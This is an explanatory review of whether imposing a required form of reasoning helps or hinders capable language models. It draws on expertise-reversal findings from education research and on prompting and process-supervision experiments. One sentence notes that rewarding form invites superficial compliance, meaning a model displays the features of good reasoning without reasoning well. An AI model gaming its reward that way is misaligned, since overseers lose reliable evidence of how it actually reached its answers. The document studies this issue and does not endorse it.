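# Does supervising the form of reasoning help or hinder models that already reason well?

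## What it means to supervise the form of reasoning

Supervising the form of reasoning means telling an AI system how to work through a problem, as well as what counts as a right answer. A developer might require numbered steps, a particular method, reasoning in English only, or a solution that a non-expert can check. Teachers make similar demands of students, and educational psychologists have found that detailed guidance helps beginners but can hold back people who already know the material, an effect they call expertise reversal. Language models now solve many hard problems without any instruction on method, so detailed guidance might hold them back too. A procedure that helps a weak model may make a strong one less accurate, though it may also produce reasoning that people can follow.

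### Language models and how they learn to reason

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after the words "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The program usually selects a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

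A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Writing out steps can help because each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just written. Once the text contains "3 × 8 = 24", the model can continue from 24 instead of producing the final figure in one go. Chain of thought became popular as a prompting technique, with users asking for it in the question. Developers now also widely use it as training material, as Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

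Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The developer collects problems with example solutions and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make each token of the solutions more likely. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt gets a score, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole solution as one sequence of choices. The score can come from a program that checks the result, a second model trained to predict scores (a reward model), or the environment in which the model acts. A common version compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If two attempts out of eight reach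 the right answer and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. The update then makes the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each.

Whether to score the final result or each step is a separate choice. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, called the first approach outcome-based and the second process-based. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes the difference by what the learner observes. In both cases the learner sees the full sequence of steps and a verdict on the result, but under process supervision it also sees a verdict on every step. Intermediate schemes give a verdict on, say, every fifth step, and they become outcome supervision when the gap between verdicts reaches the length of the solution.

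Judging reasoning steps takes a lot of work because an expert or a formal proof checker has to examine each one, so developers train a process reward model, or step grader, to predict the verdicts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for such a grader. It can help choose among possible solutions when the reasoning model is in use, and it can supply the score in reinforcement learning.

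### One problem, three solutions

A baker makes 3 trays of 8 rolls. She sells half of the rolls in the morning and a third of what is left in the afternoon. How many rolls remain? The answer is 8, and all three of these solutions reach it.

- Solution A: (1) 3 × 8 = 24 rolls. (2) She sells half in the morning, which leaves 12. (3) A third of 12 is 4, so she sells 4 in the afternoon. (4) 8 rolls remain.
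- Solution B: (1) 3 × 8 = 24 rolls. (2) She sells half in the morning, which leaves 12. (3) A third of 24 is 8, so she sells 8 in the afternoon. (4) 8 rolls remain.
- Solution C: (1) 3 × 8 = 24 rolls. (2) She sells half in the morning, which leaves 12. (3) A third of 24 is 8, so she sells 8 in the afternoon. (4) 12 − 8 = 4. (5) Wait, it should be a third of what is left, and that is 12. (6) A third of 12 is 4. (7) 12 − 4 = 8 rolls remain.

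B and C contain the same misreading on line 3. C corrects it, but B ends with an answer that its own figures do not support, since 12 − 8 is 4.

An answer checker compares the last number with the known answer and passes A, B and C. A style rule might allow at most four numbered lines and forbid second thoughts. That rule passes A and B but fails C.

A step grader's verdicts depend on how its makers chose to treat the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also had their labellers stop at the first error, and they scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, objected that this ignores successful repairs. They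 count a step as wrong if it builds on an error and right if it corrects the error or starts afresh without one, and they use the final step's score as the score for the whole solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead proposes deleting whatever the model has retracted and grading the derivation that remains.

Suppose a grader gives 0.98 to any step its rule counts as right and 0.05 to any step the rule counts as wrong. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much scores can differ when rules disagree about a step.

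| | Answer checker | Style rule | Steps multiplied, all wrong after the first error | Final step's score, repairs credited | Steps multiplied, retracted lines deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | pass | pass | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Solution B | pass | pass | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Solution C | pass | fail | 0.0000003 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Under the strictest rule, C scores far below B only because C has more lines after the slip, even though C's reasoning is sounder. Under the other two step rules, C scores the same as A or close to it.

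One widespread method of automatic labelling runs several continuations from a step and marks the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. A model that repairs its own mistakes will often get from line 3 to the answer 8, so the method can mark a false line as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counters this by instructing the labelling model to mark a step correct only if the later reasoning does not have to fix a flaw in it.

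Solutions like B are why people want process supervision. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that step labels often reveal errors that are invisible from final answers. Under outcome supervision, B earns full marks, and the update reinforces its false third line along with the rest. Uesato and colleagues print a real example, from a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the correct total of 12 for two days.

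### Four demands under one name

People use "process supervision" for at least four demands, and a solution can meet any one of them while failing another.

One demand is that each step be correct. Line 3 of solution B fails it.

Another concerns the procedure. A teacher might want the fractions combined first. Half of the rolls are left after the morning and two thirds of those are left after the afternoon, so ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ of the rolls remain, and a third of 24 is 8. Solution A does not do this, so a grader that insisted on the fraction method would mark it down even though nothing in it is false.

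Another aspect is style, which includes language and layout. Solution A could be written in French, in a single paragraph or in a table without changing its arithmetic.

The remaining demand is legibility, meaning how readily a person or a weaker model can tell from the written reasoning whether it is right. The line "24 ÷ 3 = 8" is true and brief, but a child who has not seen why the two fractions make a third cannot check it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some define it by whether a weak checker can catch bad answers, others by whether a human can follow the text. A chain of thought that consists only of "the answer is 5" gets the best score on measures of efficiency such as length, repetition and backtracking. Roytburg and colleagues therefore give a weaker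 model the first part of a solution and test whether it can finish the problem.

Reasoning can also be legible without being tidy. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a scoring guide that can give full marks for legibility to reasoning that takes wrong paths, as long as an unaided human can follow it. Solution C would score well on that scale. The guide has a separate score for coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

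A single label can combine several of these demands. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to accept a step only if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and limited to computations that a reader can easily verify. A positive label also required progress towards the solution. The labellers were therefore judging truth, checkability and, to some extent, procedure. If a grader trained on such labels picks better solutions, we cannot tell from the labels alone which of these criteria was responsible. Lightman and colleagues handled layout separately, by fine-tuning the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line. They said this was meant to teach the format and not any new skill.

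### How a form reaches the model, and which text it governs

A required form is any procedure, style, language or layout that a developer or user imposes on a model's reasoning. The quickest way to impose one is to ask for it in the prompt, for instance "list the quantities first, then write one equation per line". A prompt can also include a worked example, which is a problem with its full solution. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the requirement applies only while the prompt is present.

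Demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning have a more lasting effect, because they change the model's parameters. Uesato and colleagues classify training on complete worked solutions as process-based, since every step of the example serves as a target. They add that the distinction between process-based and outcome-based training is less clear when a developer trains only on solutions that led to a good result. The model is still trained on each step, but the developer has selected the solutions by their outcomes.

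Rewards are applied to the model's own attempts. Uesato and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can be more or less process-based, depending on what earns the reward. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for the right answer and a bonus of 0.2 for following the style rule above. Solutions A and B earn 1.2 and solution C earns 1.0, against an average of about 1.13. The update makes A and B more likely and C less likely, so the bonus discourages the only solution in which the model caught a mistake. Rewards for form also encourage superficial compliance, in which a model shows the required features of good reasoning without reasoning well.

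The effect of a style rule depends largely on whether it covers the model's working or its final write-up. A reasoning model typically produces the working first and then the write-up for the user, so it could reason as in solution C and present solution A. A rule that covers only the write-up leaves the model free to make and repair mistakes beforehand, but the same rule applied to the working penalises the repairs. Readers do not always see the working. Roytburg and colleagues excluded several commercial models from their study because the providers release only summaries of the chain of thought, and a summary written afterwards is poor evidence of the steps that led to the answer.

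### What counts as reasoning well, and what to compare

Here, a model already reasons well on a task if it performs well with no required form of reasoning. That performance is its free baseline, which depends on both the model and the task. The same model may get 95% of school arithmetic problems right and 20% of a set of research problems. On the arithmetic, requiring a form could raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points but could lower it by up to 95.

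Other comparisons are easy to mistake for this one. If a model following a prescribed procedure beats one that has to answer immediately, the result may show only that written reasoning helps, whatever its form. If grading each step beats checking only the answer, the result ranks two kinds of supervision but doesn't show how the model would have done with neither. When the form is supervised during training, a fair baseline is a copy of the model that had the same training without that supervision.

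Accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer, is the usual measure, but it is a poor measure of consistency over repeated attempts. Suppose two models both score 80%. One always solves the same eight problems out of ten, while the other has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The first model gets 80% of the problems right on all five of five attempts, and the second only about 33% (0.8⁵). Requiring a particular form of reasoning could reduce this variation without changing average accuracy, which would matter to someone who has to rely on a single attempt.

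Legibility needs its own measurement, because researchers cannot tell from accuracy or consistency whether a reader could have caught a wrong answer. Another outcome to measure is whether the written steps affect the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written chain of thought does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen in the network's numerical activity. Researchers can test this by altering or deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, using a grader to improve the steps may improve only the text. Solution B already gives grounds for suspicion, because its figures lead to 4 but its answer is 8. The model either copied the 8 from the line above or got it in some way that the text does not show.

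## Students: when worked examples stop helping

In the early 1980s many prominent educators held that students learn to solve problems by solving lots of them. Sweller and Cooper tested an alternative in five algebra experiments, published in 1985. The first compared Year 9 pupils, Year 11 pupils and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. The other four experiments replaced some of the usual exercises with worked examples. Studying an example took considerably less time than solving a problem, and students who had studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes.

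In the fifth experiment of *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper, both groups studied for the same time, but the group given worked examples then needed about half as long per problem and made a fifth as many errors. The advantage held only for problems with the same structure as the examples, and even a modest variation removed it.

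Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) reprint a typical worked example in *Learning from Examples*. A ballot box holds 3 red balls and 2 white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first back. What is the probability of drawing red first and white second?

- Step 1: There are 5 balls and 3 are red, so the probability of red on the first draw is 3/5.
- Step 2: That leaves 4 balls, of which 2 are white, so the probability of white on the second draw is 2/4.
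- Step 3: The probability of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20 = 3/10.

### Why examples help beginners

Sweller's explanation grew into cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory. Working memory holds what a person is attending to, but only a few new items at a time and only briefly. Long-term memory has no such limit, and it stores schemas, organised pieces of knowledge that let a person treat many elements as one. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the example of working out 25 × 25 × 4 mentally, which is easier for anyone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100.

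A beginner has no schema for the ballot-box problem, so they try one operation after another and check whether each gets them closer to an answer. This search fills working memory and leaves little room for noticing why the second fraction has a 4 at the bottom. A worked example makes the search unnecessary. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a particular person's working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the material they have to understand, and extraneous load comes from effort that doesn't help them learn, such as trial and error.

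An explanation that one student needs can burden another, because load depends on the person. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes guidance as a partial substitute for the schemas a beginner lacks. A student who already has the schema must still read the guidance and match it against what they know, which takes up working memory. For this reason, Kalyuga and colleagues predicted expertise reversal from the theory in 1998.

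Bad layout can cancel the benefit of a worked example, even for beginners. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1988 geometry experiment in which Tarmizi and Sweller printed the solution text apart from the diagram, so students had to look back and forth. The examples gave no advantage, and students who had solved ordinary problems were quicker on the final test. When Tarmizi and Sweller moved the explanations into the diagram, the examples worked better than ordinary practice.

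Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, pooled 181 effect sizes from 55 studies. They found that worked examples improved mathematics performance by an average of g = 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student with worked examples does better than about 68% of the comparison group.

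Barbieri and colleagues also found that examples worked less well when students were prompted to explain the steps to themselves. Such a prompt is the classroom counterpart of a required form of reasoning. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) describes self-explanation more favourably, as helping students who are gaining skill move from studying examples to solving problems alone. Kalyuga offers a way to reconcile the two accounts: explaining each step can overload beginners, while students who know more have the spare capacity to do it.

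### The same apprentices before and after training

Many studies of expertise reversal compare two groups of students, one of which already knows more. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller also ran a series of studies in which they trained the same people from novices to a more skilled level and compared teaching methods along the way. In one study (2001), they taught inexperienced mechanical trade apprentices to write switching equations for relay circuits. These equations express in symbols which combinations of switches let current through.

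One group of apprentices studied worked examples. The other explored the same material with little guidance, designing circuits with an interactive on-screen template and then writing the equations for them. Some tasks were simple, with only a few options to explore, and others were complex. Afterwards, the researchers tested the apprentices and asked them to rate their mental load. The two methods gave similar results on the simple tasks. On the complex tasks, the apprentices who had studied worked examples scored higher and reported a lower load.

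Everyone then went through two training sessions. When the researchers compared the methods again, the exploring group had improved more and the advantage of worked examples had disappeared. In Kalyuga's review, the effect of worked examples is 0.69 standard deviations before the training and −0.33 after it. According to the review, the exploring group eventually outperformed the other, but the original abstract reports only that the advantage disappeared. With 17 people in the comparison, the margin of error is about one standard deviation either way, so −0.33 is consistent with both descriptions.

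Chandler, Kalyuga and colleagues (2001), in *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*, compared worked examples with problem solving, again with apprentices. On programs for relay circuits, the benefit of worked examples fell from 0.90 to 0.23 as the apprentices gained experience. On switching equations, it started at −0.26 and fell to −0.75 after intensive training. Kalyuga treats the −0.26 as no difference because the trainees already knew something about the subject. Chandler and colleagues concluded that worked examples had become redundant for the more experienced apprentices, who now learned more by solving problems.

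The changes were even larger in the 1998 study, in which trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams. Text embedded in the diagram raised novices' scores on a fault-finding test by 1.89 standard deviations. After extensive training, trainees given the same kind of text scored 0.88 standard deviations below those who saw the diagram alone.

### When a benefit shrinks and when it reverses

The apprentice studies contain two patterns that people often describe with the same phrase. To separate them, let S₁(c) be the average score of learners at skill level c who receive the guidance, and S₀(c) the average score of equally skilled learners who don't. The benefit of guidance is then

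B(c) = S₁(c) − S₀(c).

The benefit of guidance shrinks if B(c) falls towards zero as skill c rises, and reverses if B(c) drops below zero, which means the guidance does harm. In both cases, S₁ and S₀ may keep rising with skill. The Chartered College of Teaching points out that experts usually outscore novices under every method, even after a full reversal.

This table gives B(c) in standard deviations for six comparisons in Kalyuga's review.

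| Task | Guidance and its alternative | B, less skilled | B, more skilled | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay-circuit programs | Worked examples, problem solving | 0.90 | 0.23 | yes |
| Switching equations | Worked examples, problem solving | −0.26 | −0.75 | yes |
| Switching equations | Worked examples, exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 | yes |
| Wiring diagrams, fault-finding | Embedded text, diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 | yes |
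| Coordinate geometry | Worked examples, problem solving | 1.20 | −0.36 | no |
| Using a database program | Worked examples, exploration | 0.91 | −0.31 | no |

Neither the sign of an estimate nor the size of the change in B is enough to tell which pattern occurred. For the database program, Kalyuga's text reports no difference between the methods among the more knowledgeable students, despite the estimate of −0.31. For relay-circuit programs, B fell by 0.67 and stayed positive, while in a study of engineering students by Reisslein and colleagues, it fell by 0.54 and went from 0.28 to −0.26. Researchers often report that the effect of a method depends significantly on prior knowledge, but either pattern can produce that result.

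The benefit of guidance can also shrink because stronger students have fewer marks left to gain on the test. *Investigating the Impact and Student Perceptions of Guided Parsons Problems* (2025) is a likely example. The students were learning logic with a computer tutor, and some of them practised by arranging given steps into proofs. Among students with low prior knowledge, this raised accuracy in applying rules on the final test from 66.7 to 79.1. Among those with high prior knowledge, the scores were 80.5 with the guidance and 78.5 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.68). The authors suspected a ceiling effect. With guidance, the stronger students did finish the final test faster and take fewer steps on earlier tests, gains that a measure of accuracy alone would have missed.

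The pooled evidence shows a reversal, which a ceiling effect can't explain. *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, learners with low prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching (d = 0.505, in standard deviations, like g). Those with high prior knowledge learned more with less support (d = −0.428). The average high-knowledge learner who received a lot of support would score below about two thirds of similar learners who received little. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools.

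These averages don't show where B(c) crosses zero, because prior knowledge and support both vary by degrees and each study sets its own cutoff between low and high. Individual results also conflict. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites a study of mathematical argumentation in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more.

### What might make guidance harmful

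The standard explanation is redundancy. A student who can already solve the ballot-box problem gains nothing from reading that five balls minus one leaves four, but still has to read and check it. The Chartered College of Teaching describes a study in which people read Shakespeare extracts with or without line-by-line modern translations and explanatory notes. The notes helped novices, but experts did better with the original text alone. Experts who had the notes reported a higher mental load and couldn't help comparing the notes with their own interpretations. If redundancy is the cause, guidance that skilled people can easily skip should do little harm.

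A related explanation, which Kalyuga traces to Mayer, is that guidance can conflict with the schemas a student already has. Suppose a student solves the ballot-box problem by counting ordered pairs. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to draw two balls, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them give red then white, so the answer is 6/20, or 3/10. The worked example reaches the same number by multiplying probabilities. The student then has to reconcile the two methods or drop one that works. On this account, the harm depends on how far the guidance departs from the student's own method.

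Guidance can also reduce motivation. The Chartered College of Teaching describes a psychology course in which university students kept learning journals, some with prompts suggesting what to write about. The prompts helped at first. By the second half of the semester, the prompted students learned no more than the others, were less motivated, and put in less effort. Learning & the Brain connects this kind of result to autonomy, since experts can feel constrained by support that helps beginners feel competent.

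The evidence doesn't cleanly separate these explanations. Ratings of mental load are self-reports, and they fit redundancy and conflict about equally well. In a 1996 experiment, McNamara and colleagues found that extra explanations in a science text helped low-knowledge readers, but that high-knowledge readers did better with the sparser version. They attributed this to gaps in the sparser text, which made the experts think more actively. Kalyuga, reviewing the experiment, interprets the result as expertise reversal and notes that experts in similar experiments rated the sparse version as less demanding.

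Another problem is that people who know more about a subject may also be brighter or more interested in it. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, addressed this by creating the difference in expertise themselves. They randomly assigned 93 students to read one of two introductory texts on statistical data analysis. The students whose text had additional examples and illustrations to make it easier to understand became the "experts". All the students were then randomly assigned to use a computer program with or without explanations. The reversal appeared on the transfer test, where students apply what they have learned to something new, but not on the retention test of what they remembered. Because the students were made experts at random, differences in talent or interest are an unlikely cause. However, the "experts" had only read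 a better introduction to one topic.

Other experiments also show a difference between transfer and retention. In the science-text experiment, the fuller version helped both groups of readers on questions that only required them to reproduce what the text stated. Ginns and colleagues, also in Kalyuga's review, compared studying worked examples with imagining the steps. For the more knowledgeable students, the benefit of studying was 0.00 on retention and −1.14 on transfer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the novices were learning HTML and the more knowledgeable students were learning geometry. Still, guidance seems more likely to harm skilled learners when they have to work something out than when they have to recall it.

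Whether pupils need support also depends on how hard the task is, so a pupil who is an expert on the easy version can still need support on the hard one. Lee and colleagues taught the gas laws to middle-school pupils with a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume either as words and numbers alone or with added pictures, such as burners for temperature. When the task involved two of these quantities, the pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it involved all three, the pictures helped both groups.

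Some demands have the opposite effect. Cooper and colleagues asked students to imagine carrying out a spreadsheet procedure instead of studying it on the page. This helped more knowledgeable students but hurt beginners, who didn't yet know the procedure well enough to run through it mentally. Telling skilled people how to think is therefore not always harmful. The students who benefited were told to practise something they already understood, rather than having it explained to them.

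### Withdrawing guidance step by step

If guidance helps early and hurts later, a teacher can remove it as the student improves. In *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000) proposed "fading" the guidance by leaving out more of the solution each time. In the ballot-box problem, a student would first see all three steps. The next problem of the same type would show steps 1 and 2 and leave the multiplication to the student, the third would show only step 1, and the last would show only the question.

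Atkinson and colleagues place this in a four-stage account of how people acquire a skill. Learners first solve problems by analogy with examples, then form rules they can state. With practice they become quick and no longer have to recite the rules, and eventually they can often retrieve a solution from memory. Worked examples are most useful in the first stage and at the start of the second. After that, solving problems matters more, though experts may still study each other's work to refine their style.

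The speed of fading should depend on the student. In a dissertation that Kalyuga reviews, Reisslein taught electrical circuit analysis to engineering freshmen in three ways. One group's examples omitted one more solution step each time, another's omitted one more step every second example, and the third group went straight to solving problems after the introduction. Students with little prior knowledge did better with slow fading than with fast fading (by 1.30 standard deviations) or no examples (by 0.51). More knowledgeable students did worse with slow fading than with fast fading (by 0.47) or no examples (by 0.42). The beginners' gap was oddly larger against fast fading than against no examples, and a single study can't show whether that was chance.

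Fading can also depend on each student's results. The researchers who had studied learning journals later withdrew the prompts gradually, based on how well each student had done at the previous stage. Those students outperformed a group that kept the prompts permanently. The method requires teachers to keep measuring what students can do, which Kalyuga describes as a main obstacle to tailored teaching in practice.

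### From students to models

Researchers in this field typically have students study with or without guidance, then test what they have learned. A procedure dictated in a prompt is different because it still applies while the model answers. The human equivalent would be an accountant who has to follow a prescribed method during an exam, and the studies above provide little evidence about that. Training a model on worked solutions and then testing it without them is a closer match, but an imperfect one, because supervised fine-tuning directly makes the wording of the solutions more likely, whereas a student can read an example and ignore it.

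Another difficulty is that the "experts" in these studies may have limited expertise. Kalyuga uses the word for anyone who is fluent in a narrow class of tasks, and remarks that even preschool children can be experts at paper folding. The skilled apprentices had trained for weeks at most. Other studies split one class at its median pretest score, and *The influence of the order and congruency* warns that students in such a sample may barely differ in prior knowledge. A reasoning model that solves 95% of a set of problems without guidance may be well beyond the range these studies cover. B(c) could keep falling or level off beyond that range.

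The mechanism may not carry over to models either. If redundant guidance harms people by using up working memory, it might not harm a language model, which has no working memory that fills up after a few new items. Motivation has no obvious counterpart in a model. Conflict between methods has a clearer one, because an instruction can make a less practised method more likely than the one the model would otherwise have used. *SLATE* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated teaching slides, describes a simulated student model that scored 70% on a language test before a lesson and did worse afterwards. *SLATE* suggests expertise reversal as a cause, but also suggests that the layout of the slides changed how the model responded.

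If the analogy holds despite these differences, someone could test its predictions by giving models of varying strength the same task with and without a required form. The better a model does without the form, the less the form should help. That alone would be weak support, because models that already score near the maximum have little room to improve. Stronger support would be a loss of accuracy in models that do well without the form, especially where it replaces a method the model already uses well and where the problems are unlike those it has trained on. The same form should help the same model once the problems become hard enough. Requiring extra work with a method the model has mastered, such as checking a result, could help strong models more than weak ones. In training, guidance that developers withdraw as the model improves should work better than guidance they keep throughout.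 The human research gives no basis for predictions about legibility, since these researchers scored what students had learned and didn't test whether a teacher could follow their working.

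## Procedures and formats dictated in a prompt

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave the same prompts to three OpenAI models of increasing strength, which lets us check whether the benefit B(c) turns negative. Rules that helped GPT-4o with school arithmetic seemed to make GPT-5 worse at it, an effect Khan calls the Prompting Inversion.

### One set of rules, three models

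The problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Each model received them in three versions:

- The bare question, with no instructions.
- A step-by-step prompt, which added a request to think step by step and to give the reasoning before the answer.
- A rules prompt, which described the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and set four rules. One reads "You must use ONLY the numbers and relationships given in the problem." The others banned outside common sense, required all the intermediate arithmetic and fixed a label for the final answer.

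| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini (100 problems) | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan concentrates on the last two rows, where the rules beat the step-by-step prompt by 4 points on GPT-4o but lost to it by 2.4 points on GPT-5. The benefit disappears on GPT-5 but doesn't reverse when the baseline is the bare question, which needs no added instructions. Against that baseline, the rules gained 7 points on GPT-4o-mini, 9 on GPT-4o and none on GPT-5, which solved 1,238 of the 1,317 problems either way.

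The paper includes some of the mistakes GPT-5 made under the rules. In one problem, Suzy's iPhone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. Most English speakers would take this to mean that Ben's phone is 2 years old and Brandon's is 8, and GPT-5 gave that answer with the step-by-step prompt. Under the rules, it calculated the age of Ben's phone as one year plus two more, or 3 years. It then answered 12 for Brandon's phone, although reading the second comparison the same way gives 15 (3 + 4 × 3). In another problem, a girl sells lemonade for $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 responded that this might mean the same total takings and declined to give an answer.

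On the full set, GPT-5 solved 1,269 problems with the step-by-step prompt and 1,238 with the rules. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between samples of problems, is

√(0.9636 × 0.0364 / 1,317 + 0.9400 × 0.0600 / 1,317) ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points.

The difference of 2.35 points is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.0 points. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both prompts used the same problems. A paired calculation would give a standard error of at most 0.85 points, even if the two prompts had no failures in common.

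The evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker. Its 4-point gain over the step-by-step prompt comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of 3.1 points. The difference between +4 and −2.35 is therefore only about two standard errors, so the reversal from a gain to a loss is less certain than the GPT-5 result on its own. The test was also too easy for GPT-5, which solved 94% of the problems without help, so no prompt could have added more than 6 points.

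All three models come from one company. The printed errors result from the rules about common sense and given information, not from the requirement to show every step. A ban on common sense is a poor instruction for word problems written in everyday English. If GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly than GPT-4o does, a bad instruction will harm it more, and this explanation doesn't require a parallel to human expertise.

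The paper's record also has problems. It credits the rules with a success on GPT-4o for the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, but gives the next term as 18. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next term should be 17, which GPT-4o answered with the step-by-step prompt. The paper's label for the GPT-5 version is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Only the rules prompt required the answer label that the marking program looked for first, so easier marking may account for some of the gain in the weaker models.

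### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

In the student workshop paper *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) found a much larger reversal in a small coding model. They compared the base version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which only continues text, with the instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. They added the comment "Think step by step before implementing" above each of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test.

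The comment raised the base model's score by 13.4 points and lowered the instruct model's by 15.2. This looks like expertise reversal, since the instruct model was far better without the comment. That explanation doesn't fit larger versions of the same models.

| Qwen2.5-Coder version | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| Base, 7 billion | 17.7% | 34.1% |
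| Base, 14 billion | 15.9% | 44.5% |
| Instruct, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| Instruct, 7 billion | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Instruct, 14 billion | 84.1% | 86.6% |

The two larger instruct models' scores hardly changed, and neither change was statistically significant. If skill made the comment harmful, those scores should have fallen the most.

Longer answers account for about 5 points of the small instruct model's 15-point drop. Ghoshal and colleagues cut off every answer at 512 tokens. The comment made this model's answers 112 tokens longer on average and raised the share cut off before the code was complete from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those answers failed. Among answers that fit within the limit, the success rate still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. The researchers suspect that the model's training had taught it to write explanations, which then competed with the code. DeepSeek-Coder, another small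 model, wrote only 2 more tokens on average with the comment, and its score barely changed.

Asking a reasoning model to think step by step should add little, because it already does so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in a 2025 Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked eight models each question 25 times per prompt and compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. The step-by-step prompt raised the average score by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, while their responses took 20–80% longer.

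Asking for reasoning also made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score rose, but the share of questions it got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share fell by 13.1%. Meincke and colleagues conclude that asking for reasoning can help on hard questions while introducing occasional errors on easy ones. A prompt that raises the average score could therefore be worse for a user who needs the right answer every time.

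Even the gains in average score overstate how much the instruction helps in ordinary use, because the comparison was with models told not to explain. Without either instruction, many of them wrote out some reasoning anyway. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 100 papers and new tests of 14 models, found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics and logic.

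More elaborate procedures give conflicting results. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), structured prompts helped the smaller open models most and barely improved o3-mini, the strongest of the six models. This is consistent with the benefit shrinking as models get stronger. But *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on a planning task. Two prompting methods, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for an algorithm-like search, improved GPT-5-Thinking but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. GPT-5-mini became much more likely to give no solution or ask for clarification.

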